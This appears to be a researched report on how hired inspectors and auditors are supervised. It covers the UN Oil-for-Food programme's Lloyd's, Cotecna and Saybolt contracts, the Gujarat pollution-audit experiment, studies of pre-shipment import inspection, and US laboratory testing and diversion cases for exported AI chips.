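Iraqi officials complained that Cotecna stamped goods, and so released payment, before Iraq could test their quality. They also could not require suppliers to post performance bonds, which a buyer can collect on if the goods are bad. The 661 Committee debated these protections from 1999 until the end of the programme without reaching the consensus it needed. In January 2001 the French representative expressed consternation at nearly two years of deadlock.

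Johnston told the Independent Inquiry Committee that OIP kept Iraq's tests separate from payment because it feared that Iraqi officials, if they could inspect goods before authentication, would use the threat of a bad result to demand kickbacks. The fear was reasonable, but Iraq was already collecting kickbacks by refusing to let ships unload, so the policy gave limited protection against extortion while leaving honest buyers exposed to bad suppliers. Johnston thought ministries should seek refunds or replacements through ordinary commercial channels, but by then the supplier had already been paid. An independent quality test before payment could have protected buyers without giving Iraqi officials another veto, but the UN would have had to pay for a more expensive inspection.

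## How the UN checked its inspectors

The UN paid Lloyd's and Cotecna for each day an inspector worked, so it needed to know whether the inspectors were at their posts and doing the job. It mostly relied on what the firms told it. The Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS), the UN's internal auditor, reported on the Lloyd's contract in 1999 and the Cotecna contract in 2003, and found both times that the UN had no independent check on what it was paying for.

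### The 1999 audit of Lloyd's Register

In July 1999 the auditors reported that Lloyd's might have overcharged the UN by $1.38 million, because inspectors were away from their assigned posts for about 1,800 days. The Independent Inquiry Committee's *Internal Audit Reports on the United Nations Oil-for-Food Programme* (2005) summarises this finding and the others. The sum is almost exactly what 1,800 days would cost at Lloyd's man-day rate of $770. *Oil for Food Program Audits* (Christoff, 2005) reports that the whole contract was worth more than $25 million, enough for about 32,500 days at that rate, so roughly one paid day in eighteen was in doubt. Some of the absences may have had an innocent explanation.

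The auditors also thought the UN could have avoided $1.97 million in fees if Lloyd's had sent its inspectors to Iraq in stages, as the Department of Political Affairs had advised, rather than all at once. That would have paid thirty-two inspectors for eighty days at $770 a day each. The first goods arrived about three months after oil exports began, so much of the team may have spent that time waiting for cargo.

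The auditors also objected that Lloyd's had charged $770 throughout instead of lowering the rate with each extension. The Volcker committee later reported that the rate had risen from $529, but the total price of the first contract fits the auditors' figure.

In the inspections themselves, the auditors found long delays in getting sample results and no independent check on the quality of medicines and vaccines. Lloyd's also took the weight of bulk cargo from the suppliers' own manifests, which was probably the most serious fault. It was debatable whether inspectors had to test medicines, but they plainly had to confirm that goods had arrived, and a supplier who overstated a load of wheat could have been paid for grain that never came.

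Christoff told senators that OIP had approved Lloyd's invoices without any on-site verification or inspection reports. When the auditors called for on-site checks, OIP refused and said that any complaints about Lloyd's should come from the suppliers or their home countries. This was a weak answer, because a supplier would complain if Lloyd's delayed its authentication but had no reason to report that an inspector was absent or had accepted the supplier's own figure for the weight. The Iraqi ministries that received the goods were more likely to notice a short delivery, but OIP's answer left them out.

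Lloyd's had left Iraq almost six months before the report appeared. The call for on-site checks applied equally to Cotecna, but OIP had rejected it. The auditors found a similar gap nearly four years later.

### The 2003 audit of Cotecna

OIOS issued its second report, AF2002/23/1, on 8 April 2003, after the war had driven Cotecna's inspectors out of Iraq. The table lists the main findings with the replies to them. Most of Cotecna's replies come from testimony that Pruniaux and Massey gave to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations in 2005.

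| Subject | Auditors' finding | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Price | The man-day rate should not have risen from $499 to $600. OIP also added $356,000 four days after signature for communications costs that the contract already covered. | OIP: future tender documents would list every requirement. Cotecna: the UN had imposed its own database and agreed to pay more before the contract was final. |
| Staffing | Cotecna sometimes had fewer inspectors at work than its contract required. | Cotecna: it hired up to 30 extra inspectors at its own expense. |
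| Hours | Cotecna did not provide 24-hour service at Zakho and Trebil, and OIP took no action. | Cotecna: it had matched shifts to the border's opening hours. |
| Attendance | Nobody independent verified the attendance records. | Cotecna: it had three levels of internal review, and OIP visited regularly. |
| Northern Iraq | Cotecna's figures for arriving goods differed significantly from those of the UN agencies there. | Kulyk, formerly of OIP: checking agency goods was outside Cotecna's contract. |

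Cotecna's explanation of the early price increase is plausible. According to *Testimony of André E. Pruniaux*, the firm had based its bid on its own computer programme and telecommunications equipment, and the UN's Lotus Notes database was more expensive to run. The contract may have covered communications, as the auditors said, but only for the cheaper system. However, both sides apparently knew the price was too low when they signed the contract. If they had already agreed on the increase, they should have written it into the contract.

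The database also explains only part of the rise from $499 to $600 per inspector-day. Cotecna's first contract was worth $4.9 million, enough for about 9,800 inspector-days at $499. Spread over those days, the $356,000 for the database comes to $36 a day, about a third of the increase. Even $600 was less than the $676 that Lloyd's, the UN's former inspectors, had bid.

The extra inspectors are a weaker defence. Cotecna needed about eighty people to keep sixty-seven at their posts, so many of the extra inspectors were covering for colleagues on leave. Their number is also little evidence of how many people were at Trebil on a particular day, which was the auditors' question.

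### Cotecna's internal reviews

Pruniaux told the Senate subcommittee that Cotecna's work was reviewed by the team leader at each site, a contract manager in Amman and the head office in Geneva. The contract manager spoke to staff at the sites daily and audited each site in detail about every two months. Pruniaux inspected the sites himself twice a year. Cotecna also sent OIP daily reports on how many authentications each site had completed, and reported on those still pending.

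These reviews could have caught a badly kept file or a slow team. They were less suited to checking the firm's bills, because Cotecna was paid for each inspector-day and would have lost money by reporting an absence. Ventham reported undercounted and missing deliveries and knew of no action taken in response, which also suggests that reports of problems could stall inside the firm.

OIP sent people to check on the inspections. Larsen visited in 1999, and Kulyk went to Iraq three times in less than three years at OIP. But nobody from the UN was there to supervise Cotecna day to day. Fox News' *U.N. Audit Found Early Oil-for-Food Problems* reports that the auditors concluded that, without a contract manager, the UN could not be sure the firm was doing what it had promised. OIP's customs experts in New York handled part of the supervision, but there were only five or six of them in late 1998,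 and they were also reviewing the programme's contracts.

The UN might have been able to check on the inspectors using staff already in Iraq. It had 151 international observers there to monitor the distribution of goods, and a separate audit in 2000, which the Independent Inquiry Committee also summarises, found 48 of them doing administrative work. If one of them had visited each border post unannounced every month or so, OIP would have had some evidence of whether the inspectors were there. The visits would have cost little, though Iraq might have objected.

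### Missing deliveries in the north

The disagreement over arrivals in northern Iraq is harder to judge. *UN auditors fault oil-for-food monitor* (Sands and Bushinsky, 2004) reports that the auditors called the discrepancies "massive" and accused Cotecna of using unauthorised subcontractors. Fox News reported that no inspectors were on the job in the north. The commentary *Very U.N.-Attractive* describes the finding more narrowly, saying that inspectors were absent at some hours, which fits the auditors' complaint about Zakho.

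Trucks could pass an unattended post without being recorded. But suppliers to the UN agencies also had less reason to stop, since their payment did not depend on authentication. Kulyk told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that OIP had asked for Cotecna's help with these goods in order to gather statistics and, to some degree, reconcile arrivals. So a gap between the two sets of figures was likely even if the inspectors worked well. Because of that gap, the UN still could not use Cotecna's numbers to find out what had reached the north.

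The auditors recommended that the UN recover an "appropriate amount" from Cotecna, and reduce the contract price if the UN would accept shorter hours. According to Pruniaux, Cotecna nevertheless stayed on the programme until late 2004.

### The Volcker committee's view

In January 2005 the Independent Inquiry Committee called OIOS's individual audits capable. It noted the auditors' view that the contractors had misunderstood or failed to follow their original terms and that OIP had not monitored them adequately. But in March its Second Interim Report said the Committee had not yet commented on the substance of the Cotecna findings. The Committee later found no systematic failure, though without a full review. This gives Cotecna some support but does not settle whether the firm was understaffed or overcharged.

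OIP could not show that the inspections it paid for had taken place. This was a larger problem than the money lost, which was modest. The committee put the losses found by all three audits of inspection contracts, including one audit of the oil inspector Saybolt, at about $1.4 million after subtracting withdrawn recommendations. By comparison, the programme paid its banking and inspection contractors $178 million in fees.

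### Why the audits changed little

OIOS completed no fieldwork in the programme's first two years, apart from work on war compensation, and finished two-thirds of its audits in the last three years. The Cotecna report came less than eight months before the UN handed over the programme, and the Independent Inquiry Committee found no sign of a follow-up audit.

Few people saw OIOS's audit reports. OIOS normally sent them to the head of the office it had audited, with copies to a few other UN departments and the external auditors. From 1997 it also listed its reports for the General Assembly and briefed governments that asked. In August 2000 it proposed sending the reports to the Security Council. According to Christoff, Sevan objected that this would blur the line between internal and external audit. The Deputy Secretary-General refused the request, and OIOS dropped it. Someone leaked the Cotecna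 audit to the press in May 2004, and the Volcker committee published it with 57 others in January 2005.

The programme also had very few auditors, two in 1996 and six by 2002. The UN's external auditors recommended twelve for every $1 billion of spending, so six were enough for about $500 million, a small fraction of what passed through the programme. On the same basis, the Volcker committee calculated that the programme needed more than 160 auditors at its height in 2000, an unrealistic target for OIOS, which had only 124 professional staff for the entire UN in 2004. OIOS staff told the committee that they were chronically understaffed, but the committee found no case in which OIOS had raised a general warning with UN management.

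The programme's managers influenced what those few auditors looked at, partly because the offices under audit helped pay for them. In May 2002 Sevan refused to fund a risk assessment of one of OIP's divisions, citing financial reasons. OIP also encouraged the auditors to concentrate on Iraq. Only four of their 55 field audits dealt with headquarters functions, and none examined the prices in Iraq's import contracts. The auditors believed the 661 Committee was responsible for those contracts, so they never tested the price review that was supposed to catch kickbacks.

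Sevan may have had a personal reason to discourage scrutiny. The Volcker committee found that he had asked Iraq to sell oil to a trading company on favourable terms, and called this a grave conflict of interest. At the Senate subcommittee's hearing, Senator Norm Coleman asked whether this explained Sevan's resistance to audits, but produced no direct evidence of a link.

Even when managers accepted a recommendation, they did not always carry it out. When auditors returned to a UN housing project in northern Iraq, they found that managers had put only 11 of 45 earlier recommendations into effect and had falsely reported another 12 as complete. OIOS's records, which list only 22 of 179 critical recommendations on the programme as not implemented, may therefore overstate how many were carried out.

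### A bribery allegation against an oil inspector

A bribe like the one Iraq allegedly paid to one of Saybolt's oil inspectors would have been hard to find in an internal audit. The tanker *Essex* loaded at the Mina al-Bakr platform in May and August 2001. Saybolt's lawyer, John Denson, told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that the ship took on about 230,000 extra barrels each time, after the inspectors had certified the cargo and returned to their living quarters. Senator Coleman put the total at 500,000 barrels, worth $9 million.

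According to Coleman, Iraqi documents recorded an agreement to pay a Portuguese inspector 2 percent of the value of the extra oil for helping to falsify the shipping papers. That would have been $180,000. The documents show payments of $86,119 in September 2001 and $19,700 in March 2002, a total of $105,819.

The subcommittee had some evidence from outside the Iraqi government. Saybolt e-mails place the inspector in Baghdad around 4 March 2002, the date of the second payment, and bank records show a cash deposit of only $5,000 after he returned to Portugal. The deposit could have come from somewhere else, and an Iraqi official could have recorded a bribe and kept the money. But the travel dates fit the Iraqi records closely, so the allegation deserves to be taken seriously.

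The hearing did not resolve the allegation against the inspector. In February 2005 he still worked for Saybolt, which was investigating the allegation. Denson said Saybolt had seen only parts of the subcommittee's evidence before the hearing, and promised disciplinary action if the allegation proved credible.

Saybolt had changed its procedures soon after the loadings came to light. Inspectors stayed on board until a tanker left. If departure was delayed, they put numbered, sealed caps on the loading valves and checked them again before the tanker sailed. These steps mattered more at Mina al-Bakr than they would have elsewhere, because Iraq never installed working meters there, so Saybolt had to measure the cargo with a less accurate method.

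Denson said Saybolt knew of no further cases, and the firm told the 661 Committee that earlier cases were extremely unlikely. The new rules made it much harder to load extra oil without an honest inspector noticing, but they protected less against a dishonest inspector, who could ignore a broken seal unless a colleague or the receiving port also checked the numbers.

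## What studies of hired inspectors have found

The UN hired one inspection firm at a time for Iraq's borders. With no inspectors chosen or paid differently to compare it with, it is hard to tell how much the hiring arrangement mattered. Economists have made such comparisons elsewhere, and the best evidence comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Other economists have studied governments that hired private firms, including Cotecna, to inspect their imports.

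### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its most polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. At most of the smaller ones, a certified private firm measures air and wastewater pollutants in three seasons of the year and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the firm. A firm may audit the same factory for only three years in a row, and can lose its certificate for false reports. But factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors probably skipped some measurements.

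*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a test of a different arrangement, run with the regulator. The sample was all 473 factories subject to these private audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to new rules for 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 carried on as before.

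| | Usual audits | Audits under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory | A central pool |
| Fee | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees |
| Repeat measurements | None affecting the auditor | 20 percent of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, a fee of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees |

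Staff from engineering colleges made the repeat measurements, or "backchecks", typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. They tested for the same pollutants at the same places. The colleges were not allowed to audit these factories, so they had no business to win by being lenient. Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent college staff to factories under the usual rules, without telling the auditors, to check how accurate ordinary reports were.

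The ordinary reports were very inaccurate. For dust and soot from boiler chimneys, auditors reported 7 percent of factories as over the legal limit, but 59 percent of the backchecks were over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the backchecks. Auditors seem to have written down numbers that would pass without attracting attention. They even reported some very clean factories as dirtier than they were, perhaps because making up an acceptable reading was cheaper than taking a real one.

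Across all pollutants, about 29 of every 100 readings falsely showed a factory to be within the limit under the usual rules, compared with about 5 under the new rules. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more pollution at the factories assigned to them than at those that had hired them. This makes it unlikely that the new rules simply attracted more honest firms.

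Factories under the new rules also cut their pollution, which was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average about six months after the last audits (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the limit barely rose, because the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts. Those factories risked the most from an accurate report. In over 70 percent of cases where the regulator found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it cut off the factory's power or threatened closure.

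The effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on reporting, because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. Capping the top 1 percent of readings reduces it to about 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues thought those readings were genuine, since the factories had records of violations. The reform also did nothing about the roughly 30 percent of factories under the new rules that filed no audit each year.

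### Which part of the reform worked

The researchers introduced random assignment, the central pool, the higher fixed fee and the backchecks together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Their sample was too small to test the measures separately, and they expected some to have little effect alone. For example, an auditor paid from a central pool would still benefit from a reputation for leniency if factories could choose their auditors. An assigned auditor who faced no backchecks could take a bribe and still keep the higher fee.

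The accuracy bonus is a partial exception because it began a year later. Reported pollution at the factories under the new rules had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus started, with no similar jump at the other factories. The bonus probably made auditors more truthful, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, so something else could have changed at the start of that year.

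There is also some evidence that the backchecks mattered. When the colleges began visiting factories under the usual rules, audit firms reported more accurately at those factories if one of their clients had recently been backchecked. Duflo and colleagues cite an earlier study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, in which Di Tella and Schargrodsky found that higher wages reduced corruption only when audits were reasonably likely. Both findings suggest that paying an inspector well is not enough if nobody checks the work.

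Strobl and Xia compared two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same company differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. This result fits the pattern in Gujarat, though the study was not an experiment.

The Gujarat experiment lasted only two years. With more time, factories might have found ways to bribe their assigned auditors, or the auditors might have begun colluding with the colleges. The researchers tentatively estimated, mostly from rough figures for the harm pollution does, that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits worth $7,300.

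They also wrote that in every market they knew of, the audited party hires the auditor directly. Import inspection looks like an exception, because in most of these programmes a government hires and pays a firm to check what private importers declare.

### Governments that hired import inspectors

Importers can evade duty by understating the value of their goods (underinvoicing) or by describing them as something taxed at a lower rate. Customs officers may take bribes to allow this. In 1985 Indonesia hired the Swiss firm Société Générale de Surveillance to inspect goods in the exporting countries and report their value and tariff category. By the end of 2000, fifty countries had tried this kind of pre-shipment inspection. The firms typically charged about 1 percent of the value of the goods they inspected, and in some countries the importers paid the fee. Customs officers still collected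 the duty and could ignore the firms' reports.

Yang (2008), in *Integrity for Hire*, studied whether these programmes raised more duty. Poorer countries and those with more corrupt bureaucracies were more likely to adopt them, so comparing users with non-users would be misleading. Yang instead looked at how revenue changed within each country when a programme began, using data on 104 developing countries from 1980 to 2000. Nineteen had figures from both before and after. In simplified form, the estimate came from this equation:

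log(import duties) = a × PSI + country effect + year effect + country trend + controls + error

PSI equals 1 in years when a country had an inspection programme and 0 otherwise. The country effect removes lasting differences between countries, the year effect removes changes common to all, and the trend lets each country's revenue grow at its own pace. The coefficient a measures the change in duties associated with inspection.

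Duty revenue was about 15 to 30 percent higher in the first five years of an inspection programme. Other tax revenue did not rise, so economic growth or a general improvement in tax collection is an unlikely explanation. The result also held within periods when a country kept the same national leader, finance minister and head of customs. Governments could still have made other customs reforms when they hired inspectors, and nineteen countries is a small sample, but the evidence is fairly good that inspection raised revenue on average.

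To see how this happened, Yang compared the imports each country recorded with the exports its trading partners reported sending there. In the first five years of inspection, the recorded share rose by about 7 percent, which suggests less underinvoicing. Importers also appear to have misclassified fewer goods. This part of the evidence is thinner because only nine countries had the necessary figures from before and after inspection began.

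The programmes appear to have raised more in duty than they cost in fees. At the average duty rate before inspection, a country importing goods worth $100 million would collect $15.25 million. Yang's lowest estimate implies that inspection would raise this to $17.54 million, a gain of $2.29 million. Inspecting 90 percent of the goods at a fee of 1 percent would cost $0.9 million, so the gain is about two and a half times the cost. An earlier draft of *Integrity for Hire* put the ratio at roughly five. Neither figure includes the effects on importers and consumers.

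### Why the results differ between countries

*Tariff Evasion and Customs Corruption* (Anson, Cadot and Olarreaga, 2006) reached a less favourable result. It modelled how an inspection firm's information changes the incentives of importers and customs officers, and found that fraud could rise or fall. An honest officer can use the firm's report to challenge a false declaration, but officers might also do fewer checks themselves, or a corrupt one might use the report to decide how large a bribe to demand. The paper's estimates suggest that underinvoicing increased in Argentina and Indonesia after inspection began. An earlier version reported that fraud fell in the Philippines.

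These results can be consistent with Yang's. Argentina and Indonesia were among Yang's nineteen countries, and there can be an average gain even if inspection failed in some of them. The two studies also emphasised different outcomes. A country could collect more duty despite worse underinvoicing if importers misclassified fewer goods.

Another likely reason is that governments used the reports differently. According to *Committing to civil service reform*, inspection works best where customs already performs fairly well, because it makes evaders easier to catch. The study concludes that inspection is more of a fiscal burden than a solution when a government relies on inspection alone. However, the countries with the most corrupt bureaucracies were the most likely to hire inspectors.

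Importers can also move their goods to channels that inspectors do not cover. Yang (2008), in *Can Enforcement Backfire?*, found that importers did this in the Philippines. The country at first required inspection only for goods from certain Asian countries and exempted shipments worth less than $5,000, so importers split their cargo into smaller shipments to stay under the limit. The government cut the limit to $2,500 in May 1990 and to $500 in November. Yang used goods from countries outside the programme as a comparison, because the change did not affect them.

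| Share of imports by value | Countries in the programme, before and after | Other countries, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Shipments worth $500 to $5,000 | 5.1% → 3.7% | 1.9% → 1.9% |
| Shipments to export processing zones | 4.9% → 9.1% | 5.2% → 5.7% |

Manufacturers in export processing zones can import materials free of duty, and shipments to the zones were exempt from inspection. As small shipments became less common, shipments to the zones increased, and Yang could not show that total duty avoidance had fallen. The shift to the zones was larger for goods with high tariffs, which suggests that importers wanted to avoid the duty and not just the delay of an inspection. Some of the shift may have been legal, for instance if an exporter moved its factory into a zone.

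Yang's model shows how tighter enforcement can even increase evasion. An importer who evades duty on a share s of its goods gains

T × s − c × s² − F

where T is the total duty at stake, c sets how quickly the costs and risks grow with the amount evaded, and F is the fixed cost of using the method. The best choice of s is T / 2c, which yields a net gain of T² / 4c − F.

Suppose a hypothetical importer has $70,000 of duty at stake. Splitting shipments has no fixed cost and a c of $75,000, while using a zone costs $9,000 to set up and has a c of $50,000. The importer does best by splitting shipments to evade 47 percent of the duty, which gains about $16,300, compared with $15,500 from using a zone. If the government then makes splitting harder, raising its c to $100,000, the gain from splitting falls to $12,250. The importer sets up in a zone instead and evades 70 percent of the duty. For an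 importer with much less at stake, the zone would not be worth the $9,000.

This also helps explain why the Philippine result was worse than the average for all countries. The programme then covered less than half of the country's imports, while other programmes reportedly covered 80 to 90 percent in most cases. The Philippines extended inspection to nearly all its imports in March 1992. The shift to the zones is consistent with the finding that fraud fell there, because an importer whose goods enter duty-free has less reason to declare a false value.

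### Comparison with the UN's arrangement

The UN's arrangement resembled the reformed audits in Gujarat in that suppliers neither chose nor paid the inspectors. The money came from Iraqi oil, but the UN controlled it, so Iraq could not stop paying a firm it disliked. This arrangement was probably an advantage, because a supplier who wanted a false authentication had to corrupt an inspector instead of hiring a more lenient firm.

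But the UN did not routinely do anything like the backchecks. OIOS found that no independent party verified even the inspectors' attendance, and the UN paid Cotecna a man-day rate that did not depend on accuracy. Because the experiment tested independent payment and backchecks together, it cannot show that independent payment alone would have kept the UN's inspectors accurate.

Backchecks would have been possible for some programme goods. A second team could have visited ministry warehouses a week or two after delivery, recounted one consignment in five and compared the result with the authentication sheet. This would have worked better for pumps and generators than for food. The team would have needed the ministry's permission to enter, and a ministry that had agreed to accept poor goods would have had reason to refuse.

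In Gujarat, the researchers randomly assigned factories to several audit firms, while the UN gave all its border work to one firm, first for political reasons and later after a new tender. That firm depended on the UN, not on suppliers, for its next contract, so it had little reason to insist on inspections that OIP did not want.

We can learn much less about Iraq from the revenue gains Yang found. Pre-shipment inspection mainly catches importers who understate the value of their goods, and the government that pays for it collects the missing duty. Iraq's kickbacks depended on inflated prices, and the UN had not asked its inspectors to judge prices.

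The Philippine evidence is more relevant to coverage. Importers there paid to move their goods into uninspected channels, while traders at Iraq's land crossings could use the uninspected lane for free. But suppliers who needed payment from the escrow account had a much stronger reason than Philippine importers to choose the inspected route.

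## Checks on exported AI chips: laboratory tests and site visits

The UN's inspectors checked goods as they entered Iraq. The United States now requires an independent check of some AI chips sold to China, done in an American laboratory before they are shipped. Once the chips leave, US officials rely mainly on what exporters and buyers tell them and on occasional site visits.

The United States restricts exports of AI chips because the models they train and run could have military uses. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), lists weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation among the dangers. BIS, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, has tightened its rules on chips for China unevenly since October 2022, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule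 Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### From the factory to the data centre

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the H200, a powerful AI chip, for the American designer Nvidia. A server manufacturer then builds the chips, usually eight at a time, into servers with ordinary processors, memory and networking equipment. The manufacturer sells each server to a data centre operator or a reseller, and the server may cross several borders before anyone switches it on. Diversion, the movement of goods to an unauthorised buyer, place or use, can happen at any of these handovers or after installation.

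Servers take up little space for their value. The shipload of wheat that the *Bei Hai* took to Iraq cost about €11 million. At an illustrative price of $300,000 per server, a similar sum would buy about forty servers, which would fit in a truck or two. An inspector could therefore examine every machine in a shipment, although checking every item was never realistic for most of Iraq's imports.

### What the laboratory has to confirm

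On 15 January 2026 BIS relaxed its policy on the H200 and similar chips for customers in China and Macau. It had normally refused licences for them, and it now decides case by case if the exporter meets the conditions in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The chip must have a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second and a "total processing performance", or TPP, below 21,000. In simplified form,

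TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

An H200 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800, comfortably under the limit.

Before each shipment leaves the United States, a laboratory must certify that the exporter described the chips accurately. It checks that four figures are no higher than the licence application stated: processing performance, memory bandwidth, the speed of the chip's connections to other hardware, and the amount of memory in its package. Other people vouch for the rest of the application.

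| Question | Who vouches for the answer |
|---|---|
| How powerful are the chips? | The exporter, confirmed by the laboratory |
| Will American customers still get their orders on time? | The exporter |
| Is the buyer a military user? | The exporter |
| Who will use the chips over the internet? | The exporter, with information from the buyer |
| Is the buyer's site secure? | The exporter, who describes the buyer's arrangements |

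The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of these statements by whatever methods it thinks appropriate. When BIS announced the policy, it said the independent testing would verify the product's "performance and security", but the rule assigns the laboratory no security check. A reader of the announcement could easily think the certificate covers more than it does.

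The laboratory can test a representative sample that it selects itself. If 100 chips in a batch of 10,000 were more powerful than declared, a laboratory that tested 100 chips from the batch would have a 36 percent chance of missing all of them. But a manufacturer makes thousands of chips to one design, so the exporter is more likely to have misdescribed the whole model, and testing a single chip could reveal that. Sampling therefore suits chips better than it suited the mixed cargo at Umm Qasr.

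The rule does not require the laboratory to record serial numbers or seal the boxes it has passed. If an official later found an H200 in the wrong data centre, the certificate alone could not show whether it came from the tested shipment, though manufacturers' sales records might.

### Who chooses and pays the laboratory

BIS defines independence mainly by ownership. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing there, and it must not be controlled by companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo. It may not own any part of the exporter, the buyer or any other party to the deal, and its testing fees must be its only gain from the export.

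The rule does not specify who pays those fees, but presumably the exporter does, since it chooses the laboratory and receives the certificate. That would resemble the old system in Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors and many auditors reported false readings. A laboratory with no shares in Nvidia could still want more testing work from it.

BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason. The exporter then loses access to the case-by-case policy until it tells BIS that it has chosen another qualified laboratory. This gives laboratories a reason to be careful, though Gujarat's auditors could also lose their certificates for false reports. BIS can check results more easily than Gujarat's regulator could, because pollution changes from day to day, while the H200 is on sale in the United States and BIS could have another laboratory test the same model at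 any time. An exporter would be taking a large risk by lying about a figure so easy to check. The arrangement would be more worrying if the laboratory also had to judge the buyer.

The testing requirement also affects the chips' route and cost. The relaxed policy covers only exports from the United States, so a chip made in Taiwan has to go to the United States first. *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains that chips entering the country for the test would presumably be subject to a 25 percent tariff, which took effect on the same day as the rule. The government therefore collects money on chips that it might just as well have let a laboratory in Taiwan test.

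### Buyers with empty offices

A laboratory can measure how fast a chip is but cannot establish whether the company ordering it is real. *NYT* (2026), a Times of AI summary of a New York Times investigation, reported in November 2026 that the Commerce Department had cleared a Beijing company called New Matrix to assemble H200 servers. New Matrix had an empty office and ties to Wise Road, a company on a US blacklist. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* describes two approved buyers that had empty offices, unknown addresses and links to sanctioned suppliers of China's military.

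An empty office is a good reason to ask where a company assembles its servers, though it doesn't prove diversion, since the company could assemble them somewhere else. A visit before approval would probably have led officials to ask, but they may have had little time. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, three people with knowledge of the matter said Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

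Exporters must give BIS the name and address of the laboratory they use, but the rule does not require anyone to publish these details. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Kessler told Congress his department had handed over a list of H200 applications in confidence. Outsiders therefore have little way to judge how well the laboratories have done.

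### Shipments under the rule

Sales started slowly. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, but none had received any. On 14 July Kessler described exports so far as "minimal". According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), China let the first chips through to the internet companies ByteDance and Tencent in August. US licences reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland.

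On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed products from the H200's generation to China in the quarter ending 25 October. Kress did not say why the shipments had stopped or whether the halt was permanent. China had been restricting imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, and this is a more likely cause than any difficulty with the laboratory test.

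About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to the same article. This is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales figure of $2.4 billion, which would pay for only 80,000 chips at $30,000 each. Unless the estimate of 600,000 is wrong, most of the stock in Hong Kong must have entered Nvidia's accounts in another quarter or not at all.

US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so chips stored there have already been exported under whatever licence covered them. If a laboratory tested them first, its certificate is still accurate, but it does not show which companies eventually receive them. A warehouse holding hundreds of thousands of chips would be an obvious place for a second check.

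BIS issued another rule on AI chips that took effect on 19 November 2026. None of the four main changes listed by Morrison Foerster concerns the laboratory test, so the test appears to remain a condition for licences under the January policy. Nvidia has no current plans to use those licences.

### The case against people linked to Supermicro

A later criminal case concerns the other end of the journey. On 19 March 2026, the US Justice Department announced charges against three people linked to Supermicro, a Californian server manufacturer, for allegedly helping to smuggle AI servers to China. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) identifies them as Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder, board member and senior vice president; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a general manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor and broker.

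Federal agents arrested Liaw and Sun in California, while Chang was a fugitive when Fortune (2026) reported on the case later that month. The case went to Judge Edgardo Ramos in Manhattan. Singh, Freifeld and Nellis reported for Reuters that prosecutors did not charge Supermicro and that the company said it had cooperated with investigators. The indictment contains only allegations, and the three defendants are presumed innocent unless convicted.

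Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang directed executives at a Southeast Asian company, unnamed in the indictment, to order servers under false pretences. According to SOFX's *DOJ Indicts Supermicro Co-Founder in $2.5 Billion AI Server Diversion Scheme*, the servers went from assembly in the United States to Supermicro's facilities in Taiwan, then to the Southeast Asian company and on to buyers in China. Fortune reported that they contained Nvidia's H200 and the more advanced B200 chips, which the buyers could not lawfully receive without a US licence.

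News reports differ on how much equipment reached China. Some describe the whole $2.5 billion as smuggled. Converge Digest more carefully describes it as the value of the servers purchased in 2024 and 2025. It reports that prosecutors allege about $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. At $300,000 each, that would be about 1,700 servers.

### What the inspectors allegedly saw

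Prosecutors say the defendants staged inspections with thousands of non-working "dummy" servers. Rubenfeld (2026) reported in *Deception, ‘dummy servers’ enabled Supermicro AI diversion scheme, US alleges* that the alleged deceptions targeted both corporate compliance staff and US export-control authorities.

If the allegation is true, the inspectors could have counted the machines correctly and still reached the wrong conclusion. Counting establishes only that a room contains the expected number of objects that look like servers. To check whether they were the servers the manufacturer shipped and contained working AI chips, the inspectors needed to match each machine to a sales record and see at least some of them running. Even then, they would have known only where the machines were that day.

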